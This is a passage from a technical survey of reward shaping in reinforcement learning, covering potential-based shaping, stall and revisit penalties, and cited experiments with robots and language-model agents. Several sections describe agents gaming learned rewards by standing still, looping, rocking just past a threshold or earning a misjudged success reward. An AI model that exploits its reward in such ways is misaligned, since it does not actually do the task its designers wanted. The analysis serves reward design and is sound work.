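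The theory gives one reason why rewarding the level of progress could discourage completion. Take a task with five subgoals and ten steps. An agent that verifies four subgoals on the first step and then does nothing collects 10 × 0.8 = 8 in total reward. An agent that verifies one subgoal every two steps and completes the task on the last step collects 5. If the reward is instead the change in progress at each step, the first agent collects 0.8 and the second collects 1.

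In this experiment, though, the cause may have been more direct. The training algorithm makes an action more probable if that action's own reward is positive, without adding up future rewards. When the reward is the level of progress, every harmless action after the first bit of progress becomes more probable, even one that achieves nothing.

### Testing the "semantic trap"

Plain differences have a different weakness when the agent discounts future rewards. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, call it the semantic trap. Their reward model compares camera images from before and after a robot's movement and estimates how much closer the robot has come to completing its task. They show that over an endless episode, the discounted sum of plain differences equals

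−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the second part is a weighted average of the progress levels. Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent has an incentive to reach a state with high progress quickly and stay there instead of completing the task.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion only partly follows. An agent that stands still at a progress of 0.9 earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on every step. If it completes the task from there, it earns 0.1. The weighted average is also higher if the agent completes the task, because completion replaces 0.9 with 1 in all later terms. When an episode ends, the last level counts as if it continued forever. So if the agent can be sure of completing the task from its current state, standing still is never the better choice.

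The reward can, however, favour a fast dead end over a slow finish. Take a discount factor of 0.99 and an agent with a progress of 0 at the start. One route jumps to 0.9 on step 5 and gets stuck there. Another makes no measurable progress until it completes the task on step 50. Their returns from plain differences are:

- dead end: 0.9 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.86
- slow finish: 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61

Spreading the progress evenly over the 50 steps raises the return of the slow finish to about 0.79, which is still less than the return of the dead end.

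A separate task reward of 1 for completion reduces the problem by raising the slow finish's return to about 1.22. Only routes that jump to completion on step 85 or later then return less than the dead end. With the discounted difference and a terminal potential of 0, shaping adds nothing to either route's return, since both start at a progress of 0. The task reward alone then determines the returns, which are 0 for the dead end and 0.61 for the slow finish.

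Risk can also make standing still the best choice. Suppose a robot at a progress of 0.9 can attempt the final insertion that completes the task, but failure drops the part and ends the episode at 0. The attempt gains 0.1 or loses 0.9, so with plain differences alone the robot should wait unless it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Adding a task reward of 1 lowers that threshold to 45%. With the task reward and the discounted difference, waiting forever and failing both return −0.9, while success returns 0.1, so the robot should try however small its chance of success.

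This second version of the trap matches the paper's experiments better. On three real-robot tasks, the full system succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 41.3% without policy-invariant shaping. Tan and colleagues report that without this shaping, the robots learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there. One of the tasks is fitting a block with four holes onto four pegs with millimetres of clearance, where an attempt can easily undo earlier progress.

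The drop is still surprisingly large, because the robot experiments used a discount factor of 0.98, which kept the plain and discounted differences within 0.02 of each other on an ordinary step. Tan and colleagues describe the weaker version only as lacking policy-invariant shaping, so it may also have lacked the separate reward for success. If so, the comparison also measures the effect of removing that reward.

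They also compared the full system, which includes shaping, with training on a reward for success alone. In ten simulated tasks, the success rates were almost the same, at 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% without, but the full system needed 395 episodes to get most of the way to its final rate, compared with 560 for the other. We would expect this from the theorem, since shaping can speed up learning without changing the best policy. On eight real-robot tasks, the final success rates differed much more, at 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% without. Those robots trained for only about an hour, so the slower method may still have been improving.

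Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the task only as the success reward defines it. In Robo-Dopamine that reward is also learned, because the system gives it whenever the model's estimate of progress reaches 0.95. If the model overrates an unfinished state, the robot can earn the full success reward there, and shaping will not correct the mistake. In a test, the model correctly classified 92.8% of 180 recorded attempts at three tasks as successes, partial successes or failures.

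Tan and colleagues try to reduce such errors by estimating progress both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. When the two estimates disagree strongly, the system largely ignores them and keeps the previous value. Their proof of policy invariance assumes an endless episode, in which discounting shrinks the final potential term towards zero. If an episode ends on success, policy invariance also requires a terminal potential of 0.

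### A harmless reward for standing still

Potential-based shaping can give a positive reward for standing still and yet leave the best policies unchanged. This happens when the potential is negative. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from every progress estimate, so that the start has a potential of −1 and the finished task has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stands still at the start earns

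0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01

on every step. By the definition used so far, this stall is a positive circuit. If the agent stands still for ever, it collects 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.

An agent that completes the task and one that stands still both collect a total of 1 from shaping. For the agent that finishes, the sum is γᵀ × 0 − (−1) = 1 however long it takes, and it receives most of this as it makes progress. The agent that stands still receives it a little at a time. Finishing on step 50 adds a task reward worth 0.61, for a total return of 1.61, compared with 1 for standing still. The difference is the same as without shaping.

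A designer who searched the reward for positive circuits would therefore raise a false alarm here. A designer could also make the opposite mistake and see a deliberate penalty for stalling where there is none. With ordinary positive potentials, standing still at a progress of 0.9 earns −0.009 per step, but every other way of continuing earns the same total in the end. Comparing the total returns of looping and finishing avoids both mistakes.

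The reward for standing still becomes harmful if the shaping formula and the agent use different discount factors. Suppose the formula uses 0.99 but the agent adds up its rewards without discounting. Standing still at the start then earns 0.01 per step, so the total grows without limit and reaches 10 after 1,000 steps. If the agent instead moves evenly from the start to the goal in 50 steps, it earns about 1.25 from shaping and 1 for the task, which is less than a quarter of what it earns by standing still for 1,000 steps.

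### When the potential comes from a trained model

The proof assumes that the potential is a fixed function, but a model that is still learning may assign the same state different values from one step to the next. Suppose the agent enters a state when the model estimates its progress at 0.7, so the reward for that step includes 0.7γ. An update then lowers the estimate to 0.4. The reward for leaving the state subtracts only 0.4, which leaves 0.3 over (before discounting). If updates often happen in the middle of episodes, these leftovers can favour some behaviours over others.

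The cancellation only requires the number added on entering a state to equal the number subtracted on leaving it. A designer can ensure this by storing each estimate and using it for both steps, or by stopping the model's training. The cancellation also holds for noisy estimates that differ between two images of the same state, as long as the system doesn't recalculate an estimate between adding and subtracting it.

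Freezing a reward model was risky in the Atari experiments because agents could collect its errors repeatedly. A frozen model is safer when used as a potential, since the errors cancel around every loop. The errors can still mislead the agent early in training, so the model's quality affects how fast the agent learns.

*Event2Reward* shows how large that effect can be. Its progress model stays frozen while the robot learns, and the robot receives the environment's reward plus the discounted difference in estimated progress. The progress estimate serves as the potential and is set to 0 in terminal states. The researchers wanted to correct a common fault in progress models trained on time labels, whose estimates may keep rising when a robot stalls or loses progress.

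Their solution uses stalls, setbacks and recoveries that people and a language model marked in real recordings. If a cup slips from the gripper and falls back onto the table, no one can say exactly how much progress remains, but it is clearly less than before the fall. The progress model learned to give lower values after a setback than before it, and to keep its estimate roughly level during a stall. Labels based on elapsed time still set the overall scale.

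The researchers compared different versions of the model on four simulated tasks with the same shaping formula. They measured average success over the whole training period, which rewards fast learning:

| Training of the progress model | Average success during robot training |
|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% |
| Time labels and comparisons of whole recordings | 19.4% |
| Time labels and event comparisons | 36.7% |

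The model trained on event comparisons without time labels also worked less well than the combination. It ordered states correctly more often than the others, but its estimates within a recording varied by only 0.0021 on average, so the differences between them gave the robot very little guidance.

Across 40 simulated tasks, robots with the final model succeeded 62.5% of the time at the end of their training budget, compared with 44.4% for robots that had only the environment's reward. A real robot learned to insert a plug in 15 minutes with shaping and about 45 without it, but each condition was run only once. A learned progress reward did not always help. In one group of ten simulated tasks, robots trained with another progress model, Robometer, reached 56.4%, compared with 66.4% with the environment's reward alone.

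### Giving up policy invariance on purpose

Potential-based shaping barely helps an algorithm that compares only the totals of whole episodes. If every attempt starts from the same state, shaping adds the same constant to every total, and subtracting the group average removes it. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, faced this problem when they trained language-model agents on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a company's sales database from damaged files.

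With a reward only for success, a model that succeeds 5% of the time learns nothing from 66% of its groups of eight attempts, because all eight fail. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential that the theorem says to remove. The total reward for an attempt is

1 for success + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

A rule-based program calculates the progress Φ after every turn by comparing the agent's files with a complete correct solution. The researchers generate each task from this solution and hide it from the agent. The reward for each turn is a quarter of the change in progress, so without discounting the rewards add up to a quarter of the final progress. An agent therefore gains nothing from repeating a loop, or from destroying work and redoing it.

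The researchers tested how much the progress term helped, using 192 attempts at versions of the database task. No attempt earned the reward for success, so with that reward alone, all 24 groups of eight would have been useless for training. Adding the progress term made the rewards differ within every group. One attempt had rebuilt the whole database but never submitted it.

The price is that the reward no longer ranks all policies by their success rate. A successful attempt always earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so no single failure can beat a success. But averages can change places. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and its failures reach a progress of 0.9 on average, while another succeeds 20% of the time and its failures reach only 0.1. Their average rewards are:

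- first policy: 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33
- second policy: 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.27

The policy that succeeds half as often gets the higher reward. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. When models rarely succeed at a task, most differences between policies will fall within that limit, so it offers little reassurance. However, a policy that often comes close to succeeding is probably a better starting point for further training than one that occasionally succeeds by luck.

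Hu and colleagues compared several rewards using a 9-billion-parameter model and 18 test tasks. Training on success alone left the average score unchanged at 0.25. Their progress reward and a reward for the level of progress both raised it to 0.29. The level reward used a discount factor of 0, so it gave the agent no incentive to wait in order to collect more reward later. Even so, more attempts with the level reward ran out of space before the agent submitted anything.

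The clearest advantage for differences was that the model solved two of the 18 tasks (11%) at least once in five tries, compared with one (6%).

### Noisy judgements as a potential

A potential can also be learned from the judgments of a language model that is often wrong. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked language models which of two successive states was closer to the goal. They trained a scoring model on the answers, with the usual loss for comparisons, and rewarded the agent for the plain difference between the scores of successive states.

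They chose differences because of what happens when the language model is unsure. If it prefers the second state in a share c of its answers to the same question, the loss is smallest when the two scores differ by

log(c/(1 − c))

The difference between the two scores is about 2.2 at c = 0.9 and about 1.1 at c = 0.75. At c = 0.5, when the answers are no better than chance, the scores are equal and the reward for the step is 0. A level reward would still give the agent the full score of the new state, which might be arbitrary.

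Lin and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal behind zero, one or two locked doors. GPT-4 ranked at least 98% of the pairs correctly, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ranked about 90% correctly. With either model, agents trained on differences learned faster and ended with higher returns than agents trained on levels. In the worlds with locked doors, two weaker models ranked only 54% to 65% of pairs correctly, and agents trained with their rankings failed to learn from either reward when each pair had been ranked only once. The researchers suggest querying weak models several times about the same pair, so that the scores reflect the models' uncertainty.

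Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose inconsistent answers, but not a mistake it makes every time. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, rewarding levels worked better than rewarding differences with the two weaker models. The researchers attribute this to their prompt, which asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two successive states, although the robot also has to avoid falling.

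A consistent mistake in the learned scores matters more here than in *Event2Reward*, because the scores replace the task reward instead of adding to it. Without a task reward, fully potential-based shaping would be useless, since every policy would have the same return. The plain difference works only because it keeps the score of the final state, which now defines the task. If a state other than the goal has the highest score, the best policy under these differences is to go to that state and stop, so the agent stalls even though no loop increases its return. In most of their tests, Lin and colleagues added a small penalty for every step, but this cannot correct the scores. It penalizes waiting everywhere, including in states where the agent has good reason to wait.

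## Penalising steps that barely change the state

Instead of charging for every step, a designer can charge only for steps that leave the state almost as it was. This state-difference penalty adds the following to the reward:

- −λ if d(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) < ε
- 0 otherwise

Here d and ε are the distance and threshold from the definition of a stall, and λ is now the size of the penalty rather than the weight of the learned reward. Papers call this a stalling, stagnation, idling or no-progress penalty.

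A smooth version of the penalty is −λ × max(0, 1 − d/ε). It subtracts λ from the reward if nothing changes, half as much if the change is ε/2, and nothing if the change is ε or more. Under the fixed version, a robot that shifts a stuck drawer very slightly gets the same penalty as one that does nothing. Under the smooth version, its penalty is a little smaller, so it can learn that pulling harder helps.

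### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a stalled step earns c from the learned reward, and finishing from the same state returns V. Stalling for ever then returns (c − λ)/(1 − γ), which is less than V if

λ > c − (1 − γ)V

In the two-cell world, c is 0.2, V is 1 and γ is 0.9, so any λ above 0.1 is enough to make stalling worse than finishing at once. With λ = 0.15, the return from staying in A forever falls from 2 to 0.5. Staying for one step and then finishing returns 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95, which is less than the 1 from finishing at once.

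The required penalty λ grows with the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 it must exceed 0.19. It also grows with the distance to the goal. If the finishing reward of 1 is 20 steps away and the agent earns nothing on the way, V is about 0.14 at γ = 0.9, and λ must exceed about 0.19.

A simple rule is to set λ at least as high as c. Standing still then never earns a positive reward, so it cannot return more than a route to the goal whose return is positive. But a learned reward gives different scores in different states, and the designer rarely knows the highest score an agent could get by standing still. Capping the learned reward solves this, because the designer can then use the cap as c.

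No value of λ affects the other loop. Every step between A and B changes the state, so the agent never pays:

| Behaviour | No penalty | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in A for ever | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −8 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The penalty makes going back and forth the best policy, when it would otherwise be only as good as staying put, and the task remains unfinished. A robot can avoid the penalty in the same way by rocking back and forth slightly more than ε. A designer who logs only the share of motionless steps would conclude that the penalty had worked.

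### Choosing what counts as a change

A simulator can supply the raw state, such as positions and speeds, but these come in different units, so the designer has to decide how many degrees of joint rotation count as much as a centimetre of travel, or use a single quantity such as the speed of the robot's body.

Comparing camera images avoids this choice, but the images include irrelevant changes. A moving shadow can hide a stall. A robot's arm may fill much of the image, so the robot could avoid the penalty by waving its arm while the object stays where it is.

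A trained network condenses an image into numbers called learned features. These can leave out shadows, but they can also lose small objects. In one task in *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026), a robot inserts a peg about 2 centimetres across. The network divides its input image into patches, and the peg, about seven pixels across, fits inside one of them. Pushing the peg further in barely changes the features, so a penalty on small feature changes could punish the most important steps of the task.

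The threshold has to lie above the sensor noise and below the smallest useful movement, which is sometimes impossible when movement is measured over one step. If the readings of a motionless robot vary by up to 0.02 and careful work moves it by 0.01 per step, no threshold separates the two. Over ten steps, the careful movement adds up to 0.1 and the noise is still at most 0.02, so a threshold of 0.05 works. But the penalty then starts several steps after the robot stops and continues for several steps after it resumes.

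Comparing states further apart can also catch some cycles. If the penalty compares states two steps apart, every revisit to A or B incurs a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.15, going back and forth forever gives a return of 0.65, less than finishing. The agent can still gain by waiting for one step and then finishing, which gives 1.1, because it has left the idle state by the time of the comparison. A three-state cycle also avoids the penalty. Comparing states 12 steps apart catches cycles of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 steps but misses those of 5. Catching cycles of every length requires a memory of the whole episode, which the revisit penalties in the next section have.

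### Legged robots that put off walking

An agent can benefit from stalling even when it gets no reward for standing still. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot in simulation to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away. Each episode lasted six seconds, and the reward for being near the target came only in the last second, so the robot could choose its own route and pace. Throughout the episode it received penalties for motor torque, collisions, abrupt changes of action and similar faults.

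Walking was penalised more than standing, and discounting reduced the weight of later penalties, so the best policy was to wait until the last moment and then sprint. Rudin and colleagues wanted the robot to use all the available time or to wait at the target. They also point out that the energy a real robot uses should not be discounted. Their training algorithm needed a discount factor below 1 for stability, so they kept discounting and added a small stalling penalty. It applies when the robot moves at less than 0.1 metres per second and is more than 0.5 metres from the target.

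The sizing formula shows why a small penalty can be enough. Let C be the discounted cost of the walk, counted from its first step. Waiting one step reduces that cost to γC and does not delay the reward at the target, which comes at a fixed time. So waiting saves (1 − γ)C, and the penalty only has to exceed this amount. If C is 10 and γ is 0.99, a penalty above 0.1 per step removes the incentive to wait. This is the formula with c = 0 and V = −C.

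The robot also has little reason to replace standing with pacing. Pacing uses energy and earns nothing, so a robot that has to move anyway might as well move towards the target. But the agent in the two-cell world earns 0.2 for every step between A and B. A state-difference penalty is therefore safer with a reward made up of penalties than with a learned reward that is positive for movement.

The trained robot climbed stairs with steps 0.4 metres high, compared with 0.22 metres for a robot trained to follow a commanded speed. The experiments show that the whole design works, but they don't measure how much the stalling penalty contributes, because they compare different task rewards and none of them removes only the penalty.

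Later work on legged robots also penalised stalls only far from the goal. *Agile But Safe* (2024) penalises a robot that stands still more than 2 metres from its goal and faces well away from it. The penalty has a weight of −20, compared with −100 for a collision and at most 10 for running fast in roughly the right direction. A motionless robot that faces the goal avoids this penalty but earns no reward for running. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) penalises speed commands that are too small when the target is distant, and adds a constant penalty for every step until the robot is close.

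### A smaller cost for actions that change something

A constant penalty on every step can stop cycles as well as stalls. In the two-cell world, a penalty of k reduces the return from finishing at once to 1 − k, and the return from either endless loop to (0.2 − k)/0.1. Finishing is better if k is above 1/9 (about 0.11). Like other negative rewards, the penalty also makes failures that end the episode more attractive.

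*UbuntuWorld 1.0 LTS* (Chakraborti, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2016) combines a constant penalty for each action with a state-difference penalty. Its agent solves technical problems on a computer by typing commands. The state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the internet is on or a program is installed. The agent loses 10 points for an action that changes nothing and 5 for one that changes the state, and it gains 100 for reaching the goal. The penalty is smaller after a change because the agent has at least chosen an action that was possible in the current state.

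This is the same as a penalty of 5 on every step plus a state-difference penalty with λ = 5. The constant penalty protects against cycles. An agent that repeatedly installs and removes a program avoids the state-difference penalty because each step changes the state, but it still loses 10 per round.

After about 3,000 training episodes, the agent opened files with nearly the shortest possible sequences of commands. Chakraborti and colleagues did not train an agent with the same penalty for every action, so the results do not show whether the smaller penalty for actions that changed the state helped.

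A constant penalty can also make a learned progress score safer. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong et al., 2026) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress from camera images on a scale from 0 to 1. On a real robot, the reward for each short group of actions was this score minus 1. A robot that stalls at 0.9 therefore loses 0.1 with each group of actions, even though the score measures the level of progress, not the change in it. The penalty does not apply to the final step if the robot completes the task.

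Adding the progress score raised success from 60% to 80% on stacking cups and from 40% to 70% on putting a ball in a basket, with ten trials for each figure. Both versions included the −1 penalty, so this comparison does not show whether the penalty helped.

In simulation, Fang and colleagues scaled the scores to add up to at most 1 over the longest possible episode and used no constant penalty. Completing the task earned a further 1. Without discounting, an agent can therefore never earn more by waiting out the episode than by finishing.

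### Agents that use a screen

For an agent that operates a computer through its screen, the obvious version is a penalty for any action that leaves the screen unchanged. Published systems seldom seem to use one. *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) comes close by penalising a desktop agent for choosing to wait and for repeating its previous action, on top of a penalty for every step.

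These penalties depend on the action, not on its effect. An agent can avoid both penalties by alternating between two buttons that do nothing, although the screen never changes. An agent that presses the down arrow twice to reach the third item in a menu is penalised for the second press, although that press was useful.

*ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rewards change instead of penalising its absence. Its agent explores a desktop without an assigned task. Part of the agent's reward is 1 minus the similarity between the screen before and after an action, calculated separately for the image and the text on it. An action that changes nothing earns 0 from this part.

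A bonus for change and a penalty for no change differ only by a constant:

−λ if nothing changed = (λ if something changed) − λ

This constant is harmless in *ScreenExplorer*, where every episode has the same number of steps, but not in a task that the agent can end. With a bonus of 0.15 for each change in the two-cell world, going back and forth would return 3.5 instead of 2, while finishing at once would return only 1.15.

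Niu and colleagues add other terms that reward reaching screens that differ from those in the rest of the episode and screens that a prediction model predicted poorly. Opening and closing the same menu should earn less from these terms as the episode goes on and the model's predictions improve.

*SEAgent* (2025) instead uses a trained judge model to label actions that lead to failure or redundant loops, and training makes those actions less probable. This could catch a loop in which the screen keeps changing, but only if the judge recognises it.

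Many computer-use agents get no reward for individual steps. The phone agent in *MobileRL* (2025) receives 1 or 0 at the end of its task, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) uses a program to score each complete attempt between 0 and 1. An agent trained this way earns nothing by stalling, which may be one reason penalties for an unchanged screen are rare. It can still get stuck for other reasons, such as failing to find a better policy.

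### Comparing with the start or with expected progress

The comparison does not have to be with the previous step. *Reward-Zero* compares the current image with the first image of the episode. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to calculate

Φ(s) = 0.7 × similarity(image, goal description) − 0.3 × similarity(image, first image)

A robot that has not moved receives the full 0.3 penalty, because its current image matches the first one. The penalty shrinks as the scene looks less like that first image. This discourages the robot from staying at the start, but not from stopping later. A robot that opens a drawer halfway and freezes receives no larger a penalty than one that has just reached the same point and is still pulling.

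The term's effect also depends on the rest of the reward. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues allow the base reward to be either Φ itself or the change in Φ. If the base reward is Φ, the term penalises the robot on every step for resembling the start, but if it is the change in Φ, the term is part of a potential.

The reward also includes a completion bonus that is always positive and grows with Φ. The bonus is larger when Φ has just risen, but there is no matching deduction when Φ falls. A robot that stops just short of the goal therefore keeps collecting the bonus, and the comparison with the first image does little to deter this because the scene already differs from that image.

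Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues call the comparison with the first image "practically beneficial", but none of their tests isolates its effect. CLIP with this comparison recognised progress in 13 of 18 pairs of images from successful episodes, and the best methods that first described the images in words recognised it in 12. The researchers did not test CLIP without the comparison. In their training ablations, they changed only the size of the completion bonus and how often the system calculated the reward.

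Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, compare the robot's movement with the movement they would expect if the task were going well. They train a model on successful demonstrations only. From recent images and a written instruction, it predicts how the image features should change over the next half second. The reward then depends on two numbers:

- a, the agreement in direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical
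- m, the agreement in size, which is the smaller of the two changes divided by the larger

The score is a × m − 0.3 × (1 − m), limited to the range from −1 to 1. Some examples show how it treats stalls:

| Observed change | a | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half the expected size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right direction, a tenth of the expected size | 1 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
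| None | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Expected size, opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A movement in the right direction still gets a negative score if it is smaller than about 23% of the expected size. This threshold scales with the expected size, so if successful robots also hold still at this point, standing still is penalised only slightly. This helps with tasks that require waiting.

The score can also deter some cycles that a plain state-difference penalty misses. If the robot makes the predicted movement and then exactly reverses it while the model still predicts forward movement, it gains 1 and then loses 1. The scores may not cancel around every loop, because they depend on the model's predictions.

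Before the scores reach the agent, the system subtracts an average score, taken from data collected before training, and divides by the spread. A stall then earns a negative reward only if it scores below that average. If the early attempts averaged −0.4, standing still at −0.3 would earn a positive reward. As with rewards learned from comparisons, the position of zero matters if the agent can choose when to finish.

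Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested the score on 400 recordings of real robots, 166 of which showed failures. They measured how often a failed episode scored below a successful one, where chance would give 0.5. The full score reached 0.95, while direction alone and size alone each reached 0.92. Leaving out the written instruction lowered the result to 0.80. Adding size to direction therefore helped, but no version removed only the extra penalty of 0.3 × (1 − m), and the test covered detecting failures, not training a robot.

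*Dream2Reward* also trained robots in simulation to close a drawer and a microwave. With its reward model, the robots succeeded almost every time by the end of training. With the progress model from *Robo-Dopamine*, they learned neither task, although the predicted reward often rose. On the microwave task, the top fifth of saved policies by predicted reward succeeded 100% of the time with *Dream2Reward*'s model and 0.5% of the time with *Robo-Dopamine*'s. This supports scoring movements instead of apparent progress, but the two models differ in many ways besides how they treat a stall.

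### What happens when researchers remove the penalty

*Dialogue Telemetry* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2026) reports a rare test of removing a stall penalty while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. The agent interviews a simulated witness about a missing person and has up to 25 questions to fill in eight categories, such as location and medical needs. It loses a small amount of reward for each question and receives 10 when all the categories are complete.

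A stalling index looks at the last three questions. It rises when the agent asks about the same category again, gets a similar answer and learns little. The penalty is a multiple of this index. A large gain in knowledge cancels it, according to the factor

1 − min(1, 5 × gain)

A repeated question therefore receives no penalty if it adds 0.2 or more to the agent's knowledge of a category, on a scale from 0 to 1. One that adds 0.1 still receives half the full penalty.

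The researchers trained one agent with the penalty and another that could see the stalling index but was not penalised for it, with 25 training runs each. When stalling had no other consequence, the agent without the penalty did better on every measure, including the number of completed categories. Panagopoulos and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the other agent explore too cautiously. The factor above may be one reason, since the penalty also applies to repeated questions that bring a modest but useful gain.

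The result reversed when the interview ended as soon as the stalling index reached 0.10, as if the witness had lost patience. The agent with the stall penalty learned steadily, while the one without it failed to learn the task. The reward deducted for each question may explain part of this failure. An agent that almost never earns the reward of 10 loses less by stalling until the interview ends, much as Knox and Stone's agent learned to jump into the pit when it was constantly punished. The stall penalty reduces the benefit of ending the interview this way.

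These results come from one simulated task with prepared answers and a reward that did not depend on a model's scores during training. They still show that a stall penalty can help or harm the same agent, depending on how much reward the agent already loses by stalling.

An alternative to the penalty is to end a stalled episode. *PUL-SLAM* (2025) does this with a robot that explores and maps its surroundings, ending an episode when the robot fails to move or its map stops growing. In the two-cell world, ending the episode after the first idle step would reduce the return from staying in A to 0.2, without having to choose λ. But this would not affect the cycle, and ending episodes works only if the agent loses something when they end. With stall detection but without the paper's new exploration reward, the robot had shorter episodes and produced an incomplete map.

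Increasing a penalty can also keep reducing the behaviour it targets after it has stopped improving task success. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) penalises an agent for keeping the same subgoal too long or dropping it too soon. This penalty depends on how long the agent keeps a subgoal, not on whether the state changes. Across the penalty sizes tested on the household tasks in ALFWorld, larger penalties always led to fewer violations, but task success was highest at a penalty of 0.1 and fell at higher values.

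## Penalising a return to earlier states

An agent that shuttles between A and B avoids the state-difference penalty because every step changes its state. A revisit penalty compares each new state with all earlier states in the episode, not just the last one. It adds the following to the reward:

- −λ if sₜ₊₁ is one of s₀, s₁, …, sₜ
- 0 otherwise

The penalty for returning to an earlier state applies to cycles of every length and to stalls, since an agent that stands still is in a state it has already visited.

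With λ = 0.15 in the two-cell world, the first move to B still earns 0.2 because B is new. Every later step earns only 0.05, whether the agent moves or stays. The return from looping forever is now 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.65.

| Behaviour | No penalty | Revisit penalty of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 1 |
| One trip to B and back, then finish | 1.19 | 1.055 |
| Two trips, then finish | 1.34 | 0.98 |
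| Stay in A for ever | 2 | 0.5 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 2 | 0.65 |

The best policy no longer loops forever, but it still makes a small detour, going to B once and coming back before it finishes. Any penalty above 0.1 makes the agent finish eventually, but the penalty must be above about 0.21 to remove the detour.

In a larger world the detour can be much longer, because the penalty never applies to a first visit. Suppose the agent can walk around a ring of nine other cells before it returns to A, and the style model gives 0.2 for every step. With a penalty λ of 0.15, one lap followed by finishing returns about 1.59. Only the last step of the lap incurs the penalty, so λ would have to exceed 1.68 to make finishing at once the better choice. A revisit penalty limits how often the agent can collect the same mistaken reward, but if the learned reward is positive everywhere, the agent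 can still gain by visiting new cells before it finishes.

### The agent has to know where it has been

The state-difference penalty for a step depends only on the states before and after it. A revisit penalty also depends on earlier visits, so the same move from A to B earns 0.2 the first time and 0.05 the second. The agent does best by leaving A on its first visit and finishing on its second, but it cannot do both if it sees only its current cell. Such an agent gets 1 if it always finishes from A and 0.65 if it always moves. If it chooses at random, the best it can average is only about 1.008, by moving to B about a quarter of the time.

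The remedy is to let the agent observe which states it has visited. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, make this argument for rewards based on visit counts, which also change as the agent moves around. Once the counts are part of the state, the reward is again a fixed function of state and action. They tested this in a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions. Three kinds of agent, one of them with a built-in memory, came close to the best possible score only when they could see the counts.

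The drawback is a much larger state space. With 20 cells, there are more than a million possible sets of visited cells. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) studied agents that should spread their visits as evenly as possible within one episode. They prove that policies without memory generally fall short of the best result. They also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and a trained network can only approximate that policy.

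Language-model agents can repeat themselves much more often when they lack a record of their past actions. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses CodeGym, a set of tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. It counts a loop whenever the agent repeats a call with the same arguments and gets an identical result. At 300 points taken from recorded episodes, the model Qwen3-8B chose its next action with or without the record of its latest call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

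Agents on long tasks often lose such records because they summarise their history to save space. Summaries raised the share of tasks with at least one loop to 57.3%, from 29.0% when the model could see its whole history. The model sometimes looped even with its whole history visible, so having a record does not ensure that the agent uses it.

### A penalty that adds up with every repeat

*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (Wagner, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) keeps a list of the state-action pairs in the current episode. When a pair recurs, the step just before it receives −1. Each further recurrence adds another −1, so the total penalty for a step that keeps leading into a cycle grows without limit.

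The agent keeps its estimates Q(s, a) in a table and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, η is 0.2, and r is the weighted task reward minus any cycle penalty. Suppose all estimates start at 0. One penalty lowers the estimate for an action to −0.2, and a second lowers it to −0.36 if the next estimate is still 0. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to try every action in a state before it repeats one.

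This agent has no access to the list of past pairs, but its table changes during the episode, so the lowered estimates partly serve as a memory. A neural network that learns only after a batch of episodes lacks this partial memory.

Wagner and colleagues also give the agent five views of its surroundings, from 9 by 9 cells down to 2 by 1, with a separate table for each. Many places look alike in a small view, so a penalty for a useless turn in one place also discourages it elsewhere. For example, turning left four times brings the agent back to where it started, wherever it is. The agent combines the five estimates, giving more weight to views it has met less often.

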